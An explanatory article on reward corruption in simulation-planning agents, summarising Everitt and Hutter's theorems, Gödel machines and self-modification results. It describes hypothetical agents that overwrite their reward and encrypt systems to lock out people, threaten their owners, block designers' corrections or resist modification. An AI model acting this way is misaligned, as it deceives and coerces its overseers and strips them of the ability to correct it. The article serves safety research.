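# Reward corruption incentives in agents that plan by simulation

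## Agents, reward functions and what can be corrupted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a stream of numbers called rewards. Its designers try to set up the rewards so that they are high when the agent does the intended task. Reward corruption is a change to that setup that the designers did not intend. An agent might overwrite the reward, replace the program that computes it, block the sensors that program relies on, or corrupt the data used to train that program. Many papers call this tampering. Another common term is wireheading, after 1950s experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains. The rats could trigger "reward" directly by pressing a button, and they pressed it until they forgot to eat and sleep.

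The problem of reward corruption is especially clear in agents that plan by simulation. Such an agent predicts what would follow from each available course of action, scores the predicted futures and starts on the course of action whose future scores best. If some of those futures contain a corrupted reward, how the agent scores them determines whether it has an incentive to corrupt its reward. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who both worked at the Australian National University and later at DeepMind, developed much of the theory and most of its vocabulary with several co-authors between 2016 and 2021.

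### States, observations and rewards

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the standard picture, in which the agent is whatever learns and decides, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment moves to a new state $s_t$. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the new state depends only on the previous state and the action, and the agent sees the full state. Real agents seldom see all of it. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be the position of all the dirt and furniture in the house, but the robot's observation, $o_t$, is only a camera picture. Such a process is called partially observable.

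Along with each observation, the agent receives a reward signal $r_t$, a single number produced by a rule called the reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. This counting rule is the reward function, and the number it produces at a given step, such as 2 or −1, is the reward signal. An agent can interfere with one and leave the other alone, although people talking informally tend to treat them as the same thing.

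A policy is the agent's rule for picking its next action from everything it has done and seen so far. Policies are usually compared by their total discounted reward, in which a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The value of $\gamma$ can determine whether corruption is the better policy, because corruption often gives up early reward for more reward later. Suppose honest work gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, while breaking into the reward program gives nothing for five steps and 1 at every step after that. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total is 5 for honest work and about 5.9 for the break-in, so the break-in is better. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the totals are 2.5 and about 1.6, so honest work is better.

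The agent does not know in advance which future a policy will bring, so it maximises an expectation. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, give it a collection of hypotheses about the environment, each of which assigns probabilities to what the agent will observe if it acts in a certain way. A belief distribution, written $\xi$, sets the weight of each hypothesis. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then its expected utility,

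$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\,u \mid \pi\,\right], \qquad u = \sum_k \gamma^k r_k,$$

and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. The formula for $u$ is the usual one for reinforcement learning; other choices of $u$ are possible, and they matter a great deal for corruption.

The agent updates the weights on its hypotheses by Bayes' rule. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain memory cell holds its reward, and then sees a coincidence that is three times as likely if the cell does hold the reward, its belief rises to 75 per cent. The mathematics doesn't exclude hypotheses about the agent's own reward machinery.

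### Agents with and without a model

A model-based agent keeps an explicit model of its environment and plans by using it to simulate possible futures and compare them. A model-free agent instead learns from experience a Q-value for each action in each situation, which estimates the discounted reward from taking that action and carrying on from there. It then takes the action with the highest Q-value. Skipping simulation saves a lot of computation. DQN, which learned to beat humans at most of a set of Atari video games, is model-free. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that the distinction is somewhat blurred, since a model-free agent may build an implicit model while learning its Q-values. They keep the distinction because some of their remedies need a model that designers can access.

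AIXI, Hutter's ideal Bayesian agent, takes the model-based design to its limit. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could generate. A program $l$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-l}$, so adding ten bits to a program's length divides its starting weight by about a thousand. AIXI updates these weights on its entire history and picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will keep choosing optimally. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is the best possible agent in the sense that no other earns more expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted in this way, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it.

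Most of the formal results on reward corruption concern agents of this general type, with an explicit model, Bayesian beliefs and as much time to plan as they need. How far these results apply to practical systems is debatable. Everitt and Hutter argue that any intelligent agent has reason to come closer to the Bayesian ideal, so real systems should approach it as they improve. But they also warn against reading too much into Bayesian results for systems that learn with neural networks.

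An agent can also perform very well in theory without planning. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, the first model-free agent with an optimality proof comparable in generality to those for model-based agents. AIQI predicts its own future return from its history and never simulates the environment. Under a condition on its initial hypotheses, its behaviour comes within any chosen margin of optimal in the long run. However, it has no simulated futures that a designer could score by a rule other than predicted reward.

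### The reward function as part of the world

AIXI stands outside its environment. It sends actions in and receives observations and rewards, and nothing in the environment can affect it by any other route. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, and he never has to consider that the game might alter his brain. The paper contrasts him with Emmy, who is playing real life. She is made of the same stuff as her surroundings, and what she does to them can change her too.

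Any agent that runs on a physical machine is in Emmy's position, and so is its reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe a typical reward function as a program running on a nearby computer, with its source code stored in memory and its output sent along a wire. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) therefore drop the textbook assumption that the reward function never changes and treat it as a modifiable part of the world. Even an agent playing a video game may be able to tamper with its reward. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and a capable enough agent could use it to set the score directly.

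Everitt and Hutter trace the route from action to reward as a chain of causes:

action → state → observation → reward signal

The reward function is the last arrow in the chain, turning observations into the reward signal. Designers intend the agent to act on the state, which then affects the rest of the chain. But the rest of the chain is also physical, so an action may change any part of it directly.

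**The reward signal.** Everitt and Hutter imagine an automated system administrator, a program that patches software and fends off attacks. Its designers have carefully based its reward function on the system's performance and integrity. While inspecting a suspicious process, the program finds a variable that correlates almost perfectly with its own reward. It changes the variable, which raises the reward by many orders of magnitude, and then encrypts the system with a secret key so that nobody can lower the reward again.

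An agent can corrupt its reward function by replacing it. For example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might work out how to write its own update and install a reward function that always returns the maximum. Changing the reward signal affects the reward for one time step, whereas a new reward function may keep increasing the agent's reward for as long as it stays in place.

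An agent can corrupt its observations. For example, a surveillance agent that gets more reward when it sees less crime might short-circuit its cameras so that they all black out. The reward program is intact and still computes what its designers wrote, but its input is a black picture. A more elaborate version is the delusion box, a device that gives the agent full control of what it observes.

Some reward functions keep learning from people while the agent runs, so their training data is another input the agent can corrupt. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is supposed to find out whether its users want rocks or diamonds, but collects more reward by preventing people from correcting its current reward function.

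Everitt and Hutter say these cases are hypothetical. They add that no link is noticeably safer to leave exposed than the others, because the shortcut in each example removes almost all of the agent's reason to do the task.

What an agent has an incentive to corrupt depends on what its reward function takes as input. Many papers on partially observable processes define reward as a function of the state itself. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) point out that under this definition an agent gains nothing by fooling its sensors, because the observation has no causal effect on the reward. They add that real reward functions only have access to an observation of the state, and that modeling this gives the agent an incentive to corrupt its observations. They also consider rewards that depend on the agent's beliefs about the world. In that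 case, a cleaning robot able to edit its own memory could store the belief that the room is tidy. They write that it is unclear whether strict Bayesian updating would rule this out.

### What an incentive is

Whether an agent has an incentive to corrupt its reward depends on its best plan. Everitt and colleagues call an event an instrumental goal if the agent can cause it and it raises the reward the agent observes. The system administrator meets both conditions once it can write to the variable. If it loses write access and every way of regaining it, the incentive disappears, however large the reward would have been.

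The definition leaves out whether a particular system can find the plan. Majha and colleagues ran a computable approximation of AIXI on grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 squares, where the agent earns reward by finding a dispenser. Stepping on one blue tile replaces every later reward signal with the largest whole number the programming language handles safely, about $10^{16}$. Other versions of the tile corrupt the reward function, the observation or the process that generates observations. Agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the tile, but agents that could plan far enough ahead stepped on it consistently, even though the optimal plan was the same for both. This is a fairly easy test because a single step onto the tile causes the corruption, and finding the equivalent in a real computer would be much harder.

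According to *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), most earlier work holds that exploiting the reward channel is optimal and that the open question is whether agents find the exploit. Everitt and colleagues judged in 2021 that agents at the time were mostly not capable of serious tampering. *Satisfied, Not Solving* cites a later study in which language models trained on gameable environments could go on to tamper with their own reward.

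A trained system also may not pursue reward at all. Once training stops, many agents run with a fixed policy and receive no reward signal. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues reply that the incentive still predicts what the system will do, as long as it behaves as if it were maximising the reward it had in training. This assumes that training produced a system that behaves that way. A forum post, *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, notes that the goal a policy ends up with need not be its reward function. An incentive to corrupt reward is therefore weaker evidence about behaviour than it may seem. The absence of one is more useful to a designer, because if the best plan contains no corruption, making the agent better at planning does not bring the corruption back.

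### Corruption and misspecification

An agent can also collect reward for the wrong thing when every part of the reward process works as designed. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high-scoring agent would also finish the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

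The boat did hit those targets, and the agent altered neither the score counter nor its view of the game. The fault lay in using the score as a stand-in for winning. This is misspecification, and researchers call the resulting behaviour specification gaming. A better-chosen reward function would have fixed it, but would not stop the system administrator, whose reward function was already a careful one. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) concludes that misspecification should be addressed with better objectives, and wireheading with designs in which the agent does not control its reward signal.

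Usage varies between papers, even those by the same people. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt and co-authors, defines corruption as any gap between a state's true reward and the reward the agent observes. This definition covers the boat's reward in the lagoon as well as a hijacked reward channel. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, describes several kinds of reward hacking, including one in which an agent tampers with the sensor that counts its score in a board game. By 2021 Everitt and colleagues had narrowed the term to inappropriate influence on the reward process, which excludes the boat race.

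Some cases are hard to classify under the narrow definition. A vacuum cleaner that loses reward for seeing dirt may point its camera at a clean corner. It has modified nothing, but its reward function now gets a false picture of the room. Everitt and Hutter list this as a misleading observation, alongside corrupted ones. The difficulty is that "inappropriate" depends on what the designers assumed, for instance that the camera would point at the dirt or that the agent would leave the source code alone. An ordinary MDP doesn't include these assumptions. Everitt and colleagues therefore accept that someone has to specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function, and under what conditions it is supposed to operate, before there is a fact about whether the agent has tampered with it.

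## Scoring simulated futures with the current reward function

Once designers have decided which part of the environment is the reward function, an agent that plans by simulation can use it to score possible futures in two ways. It can predict the reward signals it would receive in each future and add them up, or it can predict only its actions and observations and apply its current reward function to them. Both methods give the same totals as long as nothing interferes with the reward function or its output. When the agent's actions can interfere with either, the totals may differ, and Everitt and Hutter base their main remedy for reward corruption on that difference.

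### Two utility functions

Everitt and Hutter compare two choices for the utility whose expectation the agent maximises. Let $h_k$ be the history of actions and observations up to step $k$, and let $R_t$ be the current reward function, the one in place at step $t$ when the agent chooses. Then

$$u^{\mathrm{RL}} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad u^{\mathrm{SO}}_t = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_t(h_k).$$

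An agent that maximises $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$ is a reward-signal optimiser, and one that maximises $u^{\mathrm{SO}}_t$ is a simulation optimiser. Everitt and Hutter write that reward-signal optimisers "simulate evaluations" while simulation optimisers "evaluate simulations". Both agents use the same discounting, beliefs and search for the best policy.

In $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$, the term $r_k$ is the number the agent receives at step $k$, which it has to predict like any other event. Normally $r_k$ is the output of the reward function in place at step $k$, so the later functions $R_{t+1}, R_{t+2}, \dots$ all affect the sum. The agent can raise the sum by corrupting any of these functions or by overwriting $r_k$ itself.

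Neither $r_k$ nor any later reward function appears in $u^{\mathrm{SO}}_t$. The index $k$ runs over future steps while $t$ stays fixed, so $R_t$ scores step $t+100$ of a simulated future even if the agent deletes $R_t$ at step $t+2$ of that future. The reward the agent would receive at step $t+100$ has no effect on the total. The agent also can't make its task easier by changing $R_t$, because $R_t$ is already in place when the agent chooses, and its next action can affect only later reward functions.

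The sum still includes the histories $h_k$, so the agent can raise its score by doing the task, but it also has an incentive to corrupt its observations. Each reward function applies to only one decision. At step $t+1$ the agent plans again with $R_{t+1}$, whether or not that function has been corrupted. Whether the agent accounts for this when it predicts its later actions is a separate design choice.

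Everitt and colleagues later wrote the same change in terms of states, with a last step $m$ and no discounting. In this version, $\theta_k$ is the settings of the reward function at step $k$. The agent maximises $\sum_{k=t+1}^{m} R(s_k;\theta_t)$ instead of $\sum_{k=t+1}^{m} R(s_k;\theta_k)$, so it scores every future state with the current settings $\theta_t$.

### A three-step example

Suppose an agent plans three steps ahead, without discounting, and has two possible plans. It can work, which leads to states that the current reward function scores at 0.6 each. Or it can rewrite its reward function so that every reward signal is 1. The work then goes undone, and the current reward function scores the resulting states at 0.1 each.

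| Plan | Total of the reward signals | Total score under the current reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8 | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8 |
| Rewriting | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.0 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 |

A reward-signal optimiser rewrites because its total is 3.0 for rewriting and 1.8 for working. A simulation optimiser also gets 1.8 for working but only 0.3 for rewriting, so it works. The two agents may make identical predictions. A simulation optimiser can correctly predict that rewriting would bring it three signals of 1, but it doesn't count those signals towards its total.

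Security measures also affect the two agents differently. Suppose the rewrite succeeds with probability $p$, and that after a failed attempt the old reward function stays in place and the signals are 0.1 each. A reward-signal optimiser expects $3p + 0.3(1-p)$ from trying, which exceeds 1.8 when $p$ is above 5/9. Better encryption could lower $p$ below 5/9, although Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most defences. For a simulation optimiser, trying is worth 0.3 whatever $p$ is.

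If the agent could instead rewrite its reward function without doing any less work, and still reach states scored at 0.6, a simulation optimiser would get 1.8 whether or not it rewrote the function. It would have no reason to prefer either option.

### The theorems and their proofs

In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter prove two general results about these utility functions. They first define what it means for a function to be for or against corruption. This lets them separate incentives that come from the reward function's content from those that come from how the agent uses it.

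A reward function or utility function is corruption indifferent if it does not depend on the agent's actions. If it does depend on them, it opposes a type of corruption when it gives a lower value to histories containing that type, and promotes that type when it gives them a higher value. For the surveillance agent that can black out its own cameras, a reward function that depends only on the camera picture is corruption indifferent, and is unlikely to distinguish a quiet street from a disabled camera. A reward function that also depends on the agent's actions, and deducts points when the agent cuts the camera's power, opposes that corruption. Some functions fit none of these descriptions, such as one that only deducts points for the electricity the agent's actions use.

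By Lemma 18, $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$ is corruption indifferent, and $u^{\mathrm{SO}}_t$ is corruption indifferent if $R_t$ is. Both results follow from the formulas. The only variables in $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$ are the signals $r_k$, so it does not depend directly on actions. Actions can directly enter $u^{\mathrm{SO}}_t$ only through $R_t$, so if $R_t$ does not depend directly on them, neither does the sum.

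"Indifferent" is a slightly misleading word here, because a reward-signal optimiser may have a very strong incentive to corrupt its reward. The lemma means only that corruption does not itself add or subtract utility. Two futures with the same signals have the same utility, even if the agent earned the signals in one and forged them in the other.

Theorem 19 concerns reward-signal optimisers, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Any course of events in which $r_k = 1$ at every step maximises $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$. This holds even if the agent got those rewards by corrupting its observations, reward function, reward signal, policy or some combination of them, and even if its actions went against the reward function.

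The signal is at most 1, so no course of events can have a utility above $\sum_{k\ge1} \gamma^k = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Any course of events with a signal of 1 at every step reaches that limit, whatever else happens in it.

The agent has an incentive for corruption only when honest work brings in less reward than corruption could. If honest work also brings a signal of 1 at every step, it is optimal too. Everitt and colleagues mention the extreme case of a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward, which leaves the agent with no instrumental goal to tamper with it.

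Theorem 20 is the counterpart for simulation optimisers. Suppose again that every signal from step $t$ onwards is 1. This course of events maximises $u^{\mathrm{SO}}_t$ only if the current reward function $R_t$ also gives it 1 at every step, which is possible only if the course of events contains no corruption of a type that $R_t$ opposes.

For the first part of the proof, $R_t(h_k)$ is at most 1, so the sum reaches its upper limit only if $R_t(h_k) = 1$ at every step. A signal of 1 from a replaced reward function or an overwritten variable contributes nothing to the sum. For the second part, suppose the course of events contains a corruption that $R_t$ opposes. By definition, $R_t$ gives a higher value to some other history, so this one cannot be maximal. In the three-step example, rewriting produces signals of 1 throughout but scores of only 0.1, so it fails the first condition.

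Everitt and Hutter's indices start at step 1 in some places and at step $t$ in others. Starting at $t$ is the natural choice for an agent making a decision, since it can no longer change anything earlier. The proof also assumes, without saying so, that $R_t$ gives some history a 1 at every step. If $R_t$ never gives more than 0.9, a history that scores 0.9 at every step is maximal even though it never scores 1.

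### Why a penalty for corruption may not work

Everitt and Hutter take Theorem 19 as evidence that adding a corruption penalty to a reward-signal optimiser's reward function will not stop corruption if the agent is good at it. Such an agent can replace the reward function with one that has no penalty.

Suppose in the three-step example the current reward function gives 0 at every step after a rewrite. If the agent installs its new function before the first reward is due, it never receives a 0 and still collects 3.0. Even if the old function delivers one reward of 0 before the new one takes over, the total is 2.0, more than the 1.8 from working.

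A much larger penalty could change this. If the old function could give a single reward of −10 before it disappeared, an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ would receive 10.6 less at that step than it would by working. Its later gains of 0.4 per step would total only 3.6, even over an unlimited future, so rewriting would be the worse plan. But the penalty has this effect only if the agent cannot avoid it. Theorem 19 covers the case where it can, because the theorem starts from a future in which every signal is already 1.

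In a simulation optimiser, $R_t$ scores every simulated step, including those after its own replacement, so under the same penalty a plan to rewrite the reward function gets a total of 0 however quickly the agent carries it out. The penalty works only if $R_t$ can detect the corruption from the history, and Everitt and Hutter think it is probably hard to design a reward function that penalises every kind. The penalty is usually unnecessary against rewriting the reward function or forging its signals, because a simulation optimiser gains nothing from the forged rewards.

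### How much Theorem 20 establishes

Everitt and Hutter conclude that simulation optimisers have "much weaker incentives for corruption" than reward-signal optimisers. The formulas support this for the reward function and the reward signal, but Theorem 20 is narrower than their conclusion.

Theorem 20 describes only histories with the highest possible score, and an agent may have no plan that leads to one. For example, suppose a cleaning robot's best honest plan scores 0.6 at each of three steps. If it switches off its camera, the picture shows no dirt and earns 0.8 per step, but the reward function also takes the robot's actions as input and deducts 0.1 per step for the switched-off camera. Despite this penalty for the corruption, the robot scores higher in total with the camera off, 2.1 compared with 1.8. The theorem does not apply because neither plan comes close to scoring 1 at every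 step.

The second part of the theorem also nearly restates its definitions. A reward function opposes a corruption if it gives a lower value to histories that contain it, so a history that contains the corruption does not have the highest value. The theorem assumes a reward function that opposes the right things, but building one is the hard part.

The theorem also offers no protection when the current reward function favours corruption. Suppose the reward function of an automated system administrator gives it credit for every program it updates, and the designers forgot to exclude the reward program. Rewriting the reward program then counts as an update and raises the score under the current reward function, so a simulation optimiser would have an incentive to do it. The fault would lie in the reward function the designers wrote.

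Only the histories $h_k$ enter the sum in the formula for $u^{\mathrm{SO}}_t$. Two plans that give every history of actions and observations the same probability therefore have the same value, whatever happens to the later reward functions and signals. This holds whether or not the agent can reach the maximum. If $R_t$ ignores actions, the plans only need to give the same probabilities to the observations. So a corrupting plan can have a higher value only if it leads to actions or observations that the current reward function scores highly.

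### Where the idea came from

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that sets its goal. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its own code and a utility function. A proof searcher looks for useful rewrites. The program carries out a rewrite only after proving that it leads to more utility, as measured by the current utility function, than keeping the old code and searching further.

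If the machine keeps searching, it can still adopt any rewrite it finds later. Schmidhuber therefore argues that, if the axioms are consistent, a rewrite that passes the test is better than waiting for another one. The survey *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) adds that this holds even for rewrites that destroy the proof searcher.

The test makes it hard for the machine to swap its goal for an easier one. Before installing a utility function that is always at its maximum, for example, the machine would have to prove that the rewrite increases utility according to the old function. Usually no such proof will exist, because a machine that has stopped pursuing its old goal will usually do worse at it.

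Everitt and Hutter say that Schmidhuber may have been the first to use simulation optimisation for self-modifying agents, though he gave it no name. But his Gödel machine need not be a simulation optimiser, because it compares its options by proof and may be able to prove which is better without calculating the utility of either. More importantly, the utility function that Schmidhuber calls typical is the expected sum of future reward inputs, which is a form of $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$. A machine with this utility function would protect the rule "add up the rewards" but still have an incentive to forge the rewards. In one of his example axioms, only external inputs can change the bits of memory that determine reward. This stops the machine from writing to those bits directly, but it could still interfere with whatever sends the inputs. The designers would have to choose a utility function that scores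 the history itself to get the full benefit, which a Gödel machine allows them to do.

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey called this approach observation-utility maximisation. Everitt and colleagues explain it as optimising a reward function that takes the agent's history as its input. For any deterministic policy, such a function can assign 1 to histories in which every action is the one the policy would take and 0 to all others, so that an agent maximising it follows the policy. The policy could be to constantly forge reward signals, so scoring histories offers no protection unless the scoring function is sensible.

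In their 2019 comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues also credit Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, Bill Hibbard, and an earlier paper by Everitt and co-authors. They had by then renamed simulation optimisation to current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. In their 2019 description, the agent can score futures with either its current or its initial reward function. An agent that always used its initial reward function would never act on corrections the designers made later.

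### Separating simulation from evaluation

To calculate $u^{\mathrm{SO}}_t$, an agent needs a model that predicts observations and a reward function it can run on events that have not happened. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call the second requirement query access. The agent runs $R_t$ step by step on the histories each policy might produce, then adds up the scores, weighted by their probabilities and discounts.

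According to Everitt and colleagues, model-based agents that learn from a reward signal at each step also have an incentive to tamper. If the model is good enough to predict the effects of tampering, it will predict the higher signals that follow. An agent that plans with those predictions is still a reward-signal optimiser, even though it simulates the future.

Query access is hard to provide when a person gives the rewards directly. Everitt and Hutter imagine a household robot whose owner rewards it with a remote control. The remote works only with the owner's fingerprint and encrypts its signals, but the robot threatens to break one of the owner's vinyl records whenever it gets less than the maximum reward. Theorem 19 carries over to this setting with the same proof. But the robot has no reward program to run on a simulated future, so it would have to infer the owner's standards from rewards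 that its own threats may have corrupted.

Scoring simulated futures with the current reward function is difficult for a model-free agent because a Q-value records only the expected total reward, not the events that lead to it. In the three-step example, a model-free agent that had tried both plans would learn a value of 1.8 for working and 3.0 for rewriting. The 3.0 does not include any information about the states that the original reward function scored at 0.1. Even if such an agent has an implicit model of its environment, Everitt and Hutter see no way to separate the model's simulation from its evaluation. They left open how to build a model-free simulation optimiser, and how to design practical algorithms for simulation optimisation in general.

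Everitt and colleagues built a model-free version for one small environment, a variant of the rocks-and-diamonds grid. As in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the agent can push words to change the rules. The agent is initially rewarded for diamonds, but the grid contains more rocks, so it can collect more reward by first pushing the reward word so that rocks count instead.

Their agent learns two value functions, one for the number of rocks in the goal area and one for the number of diamonds. The current reward function determines which of the two it maximises. A standard agent quickly discovered that it could get more reward by tampering, while the agent with two value functions did not tamper. The standard agent collected more reward but was much worse at collecting diamonds.

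This works because the designers knew in advance that the reward could depend on only two quantities, and which two. Learning a separate value function for each possible reward function soon becomes impractical as the possibilities multiply. A reward program with 20 independent on-off settings has about a million versions, and an agent able to rewrite the program could produce versions that nobody had listed. Everitt and colleagues believe that most model-based algorithms could be turned into simulation optimisers relatively easily, but that model-free algorithms may be harder to convert.

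## What the planner expects of its later self

Simulation optimisation specifies which reward function scores a simulated future, but not which policy produces it. An agent that looks 100 steps ahead has to predict its own action at each step, and its reward function may change along the way. A corruption-aware planner predicts the actions it would take with the new function, while a corruption-unaware planner assumes it will keep to its present plan even if the function changes.

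### Two value functions

Everitt and Hutter write the value of a policy $\pi$ at step $t$ in two ways, one for the aware planner (CA) and one for the unaware planner (CU):

$$V^{\mathrm{CA},\pi}_t = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\,u \mid do(\pi_t = \pi)\,\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad V^{\mathrm{CU},\pi}_t = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\,u \mid do(\pi_{t:\infty} = \pi)\,\right].$$

The term "do" marks an intervention in which the agent sets its policy to $\pi$ and works out what would follow. In the aware version, the agent sets the policy only for now. If $\pi$ leads to a change in the reward function at step $t+2$, the agent predicts that it will plan with the changed function from then on. In the unaware version, $\pi$ chooses every action from now on, including those after the change.

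Both planners plan afresh at every step, so the aware planner predicts its later actions correctly, while the unaware planner is wrong whenever its reward function changes. The unaware planner can make this error even when it has the relevant information. Everitt and Hutter assume that the agent already believes its later actions will serve its later utility function, but the unaware value function overrides that belief.

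In the three-step example, a simulation optimiser has no reason to avoid a rewrite that takes no working time if it is an unaware planner. Such a planner assumes that it will keep working after the rewrite, so it expects the full 1.8. But at the second step it will plan with a function that gives everything a 1, so it will no longer have a reason to work. If it stops, the last two steps score 0.1 each under the original function, and the real total is 0.8. An aware planner predicts this lower total, so it does not rewrite the function.

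### Paying for a guard

The threat may also come from outside the agent. Suppose an event has a 0.5 probability of replacing the reward function after the first step. If it does, the agent's later actions lead to states worth 0.1 each under the original function. The agent can prevent the replacement by setting up a guard, which reduces its reward by 0.1.

| Plan | Aware planner's estimate | Unaware planner's estimate |
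|---|---|---|
| Work with a guard | 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7 | 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7 |
| Work without a guard | 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.3 | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8 |

The aware planner sets up the guard, and would do so as long as it had to give up less than 0.5 reward. The unaware planner would not give up any reward for a guard. It expects a reward of 1.8 and gets 1.3 on average.

A corruption-aware agent protects its reward function only if it is also a simulation optimiser. Suppose the outside event would install a function that always returns 1. A corruption-aware reward-signal optimiser expects a total reward of 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.2 without the guard and 1.7 with it, so it leaves the guard off. Like a Gödel machine that sums its rewards, it protects only the summation rule.

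The figures in the table are the same whoever replaces the reward function. Suppose the designers have found a mistake in it and have a 50 per cent chance of installing a corrected version after the first step. The corrected version might score the resulting states at 0.9 each, but the agent is still choosing with the old version, which scores them at 0.1. The aware planner again compares 1.7 with 1.3 and gives up some reward in the first step to keep the designers out. The unaware planner lets the correction through, as it would a hacker's change.

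### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) proves general versions of these results. In its model, every action consists of something the agent does in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, so it serves as the reward function does in simulation optimisation. The agent can make any modification at any time, so a proof that it does no harm also covers less capable agents, which have fewer opportunities to modify themselves.

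Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, because an agent that improves with experience still follows a single rule from histories to actions. The model also assumes modification independence: neither the scores nor the agent's predictions about the world depend on which modifications it has made. This rules out a utility function that penalizes self-modification, but the utility function can still allow useful changes, such as a rewrite that makes the program faster without changing what it does.

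The paper compares three agents.

| Agent | Utility function that scores a future step | Policy that acts at that step | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in place at that step | Present or future policy | Pursues only its own survival |
| Ignorant | The current one | The present policy | Damages itself |
| Realistic | The current one | The policy in place at that step | Resists modification |

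The ignorant agent is a corruption-unaware planner and the realistic agent is a corruption-aware one, and both score the future with their current utility function. If $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, with any modifications left out, their values for an action at step $t$ are

$$Q^{\mathrm{ig}}_t = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_k)\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q^{\mathrm{re}}_t = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{re}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_k)\Big].$$

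The sums are identical except for the probabilities. $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ig}}$ is computed as if the present policy will choose all later actions, while $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{re}}$ accounts for changes to the policy. The hedonistic agent replaces $u_t$ with $u_{k+1}$, the utility function it will have when it looks back on step $k$.

By Theorem 14, it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to install a utility function that always returns 1, whatever else it does in the world. The proof, like that of Everitt and Hutter's Theorem 19, relies on the fact that a score of 1 at every step gives the highest possible total. The result holds even if the agent correctly predicts its later policies.

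The paper illustrates this with a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent enter a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. After that, its chess moves no longer affect its utility. It may have a reason to stop anyone from changing the function back, and in the worst case it only keeps itself running. Or it may be indifferent to being switched off. The paper leaves open which conditions lead to which outcome.

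By Theorem 15, the ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that do the same things in the world but differ in their self-modification at a single step. This follows because the ignorant value function is computed as if the newly installed policy never takes control. The two simulated futures therefore contain the same actions and observations with the same probabilities, and by modification independence they get the same scores.

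The ignorant agent therefore has no incentive either to modify itself or to avoid doing so. This indifference can cause harm because the agent may choose to modify itself. In one of the paper's examples, a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer. An ignorant planner would not account for how the damage affects its later choices. Some optimal policies for ignorant agents, like some for hedonistic agents, perform arbitrarily badly by the original utility function.

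Theorem 16 is the reassuring one. Suppose a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy $\pi_1$ and later modifies itself into $\pi_t$. Then for every history $h$ that its actions actually lead to,

$$Q^{\mathrm{re}}_1\big(h\,\pi_t(h)\big) = Q^{\mathrm{re}}_1\big(h\,\pi_1(h)\big).$$

The modified policy picks an action that is worth as much under the original utility function as the one the original policy would have picked.

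The proof is by induction. The first policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose the policy at step $t$ is optimal and could install a successor that would respond badly to some possible observation. The model gives every observation a probability above zero, so this successor has a strictly lower expected value than $\pi_1$ would have after the same action in the world. An optimal policy would not install it, so the next policy is also optimal.

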